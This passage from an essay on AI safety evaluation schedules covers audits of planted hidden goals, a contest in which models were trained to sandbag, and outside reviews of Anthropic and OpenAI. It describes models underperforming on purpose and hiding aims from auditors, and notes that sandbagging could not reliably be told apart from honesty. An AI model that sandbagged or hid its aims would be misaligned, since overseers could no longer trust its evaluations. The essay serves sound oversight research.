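The result is encouraging, but three successes out of four give a 95% interval of 19% to 99% for the success rate. All the teams also studied the same fault in the same model, so the experiment can't establish how well they would find other faults. It is more useful for deciding what access testers should have. Most routine tests work as the fourth team did, by sending queries and reading answers. That team's failure doesn't prove that this approach can't work, but it is a good reason to give testers the training data in some deep tests.

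Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same problem to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Another agent, built to search widely for odd behaviour, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. These rates are far too low for an agent's clean report to justify a release, but unlike human teams, agents can work at every checkpoint.

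AISI also held a sandbagging contest in 2025. One team trained models to underperform on purpose, and another tried to tell them apart from honest models but couldn't do so reliably from the models' answers alone. Further training brought out hidden ability in many cases, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which made them look as though they had been sandbagging.

AuditBench (2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour for comparing auditing methods. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, which is the main weakness of testing with planted faults. A fault added in an afternoon of fine-tuning may be easier or harder to find than one that develops over weeks of reinforcement learning. The developer should plant several kinds of fault in several ways and report both the average and the worst detection rates.

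Evaluators can test safeguards without planting a fault, because sending a forbidden request through each route is usually enough to expose a gap like the one that lasted eleven months in Anthropic's classifiers.

### Reviews, grades and audits from outside

A developer that checks its own schedule decides which faults to plant and which results to publish, so outsiders have good reason to want their own check. The easiest is to grade the published document. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades developers' safety frameworks partly on evaluation frequency, looking for an interval stated in both effective compute and calendar time. In 2025 it assessed twelve frameworks and gave them overall scores between 8% and 35%.

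Grades like these make vague promises easy to spot and give companies a reason to write clearer ones. They can't show whether a company kept its promises. They may also underrate a good rule that triggers evaluations when certain events happen, because the rule doesn't include a number.

METR's reviews of Anthropic go further because METR reads material the public can't see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

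METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more critical. Published on 5 November, it agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The dispute is over whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version of the August report put the speed-up below a factor of two. According to the private version, the central estimate was just under two and was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

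METR published a separate study of the speed-up on the same day. It found that benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Brinsa adds that other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi also disputes Anthropic's later decision that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger it.

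Neither an estimate of 1.97 nor an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 shows whether a quantity is above or below 2. The developer needs a rule for such results before it sees them. Because an early-warning level is meant to leave time to act, the sensible rule is to treat a result this close as a crossing. METR's finding that the risk was low is compatible with treating the result this way.

The reviews also have limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In remarks quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a fair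 reason to withhold a research method, but the redactions mean readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

Outside reviews are also slow. The review of the July models appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered, and an ability that doubles every four months almost doubles in that time. An outside review can therefore show whether a past decision was sound, but it comes too late to be the main check on the next one.

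OpenAI's November 2026 agreements bring assessors in earlier. METR and Apollo will examine checkpoints, and ITPro reports that assessors may also see source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine, among other things, whether subversion occurs during internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

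The fourth assessor, the nonprofit Transluce, has the task closest to checking a schedule. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality and scope of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. OpenAI approves the staff involved, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the board's safety committee will receive the full report.

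Critics say this is much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

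Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support this claim. The article also says that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which made frequent mistakes. Reviewers could measure how much such agents miss by planting faults in their own material.

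The criticism most relevant to judging a schedule is thezvi's observation that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor could do much of that check without access to Slack. Given the dates of every training stage, test and decision, they could compare them with the written rules in a few days.

Annual audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, may be a better way to do this. An audit can check dates and versions and look for missing records long after the event. But annual audits are too infrequent to be the only outside check, since the hypothetical developer could train a model, use it internally and put it on sale within 28 weeks, between one audit and the next.

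### Questions to ask of a published schedule

A reader can learn a good deal from the published document alone. The table applies six questions to OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, and uses OpenAI's later documents where they describe the company's practice.

| Question | Answer for OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Could an outsider show that a test was late? | Hardly. Tests depend on OpenAI's judgement that a deployment might plausibly reach a threshold, with no maximum interval. |
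| Does the schedule cover models before release? | Partly. It covers internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and OpenAI may select a checkpoint for testing if it forecasts a severe risk. |
| Does the developer check that its tests still work? | Yes. Periodic deep dives check the automated tests, and a cautious upper bound can replace a score if the model may be sandbagging. |
| Must the developer measure how many planted faults it catches? | No. |
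| Does an unclear result lead to stricter safeguards? | Yes, in the cases OpenAI describes in its Frontier Governance Framework. |
| Can outsiders check the evidence and publish unfavourable findings? | Partly. The November agreements allow it, subject to redactions and, for Transluce, only for released models. |

Judging by these answers, the framework handles doubtful results well but gives little proof that the tests happen on time or can detect what they are meant to detect. OpenAI could show that tests happen on time by setting a maximum interval between them and publishing a log of test dates, neither of which would reveal anything useful to a competitor. Showing that the tests can detect problems would take more work, but even planting 20 faults and reporting how many the tests missed would help readers judge how much to trust a clean result.
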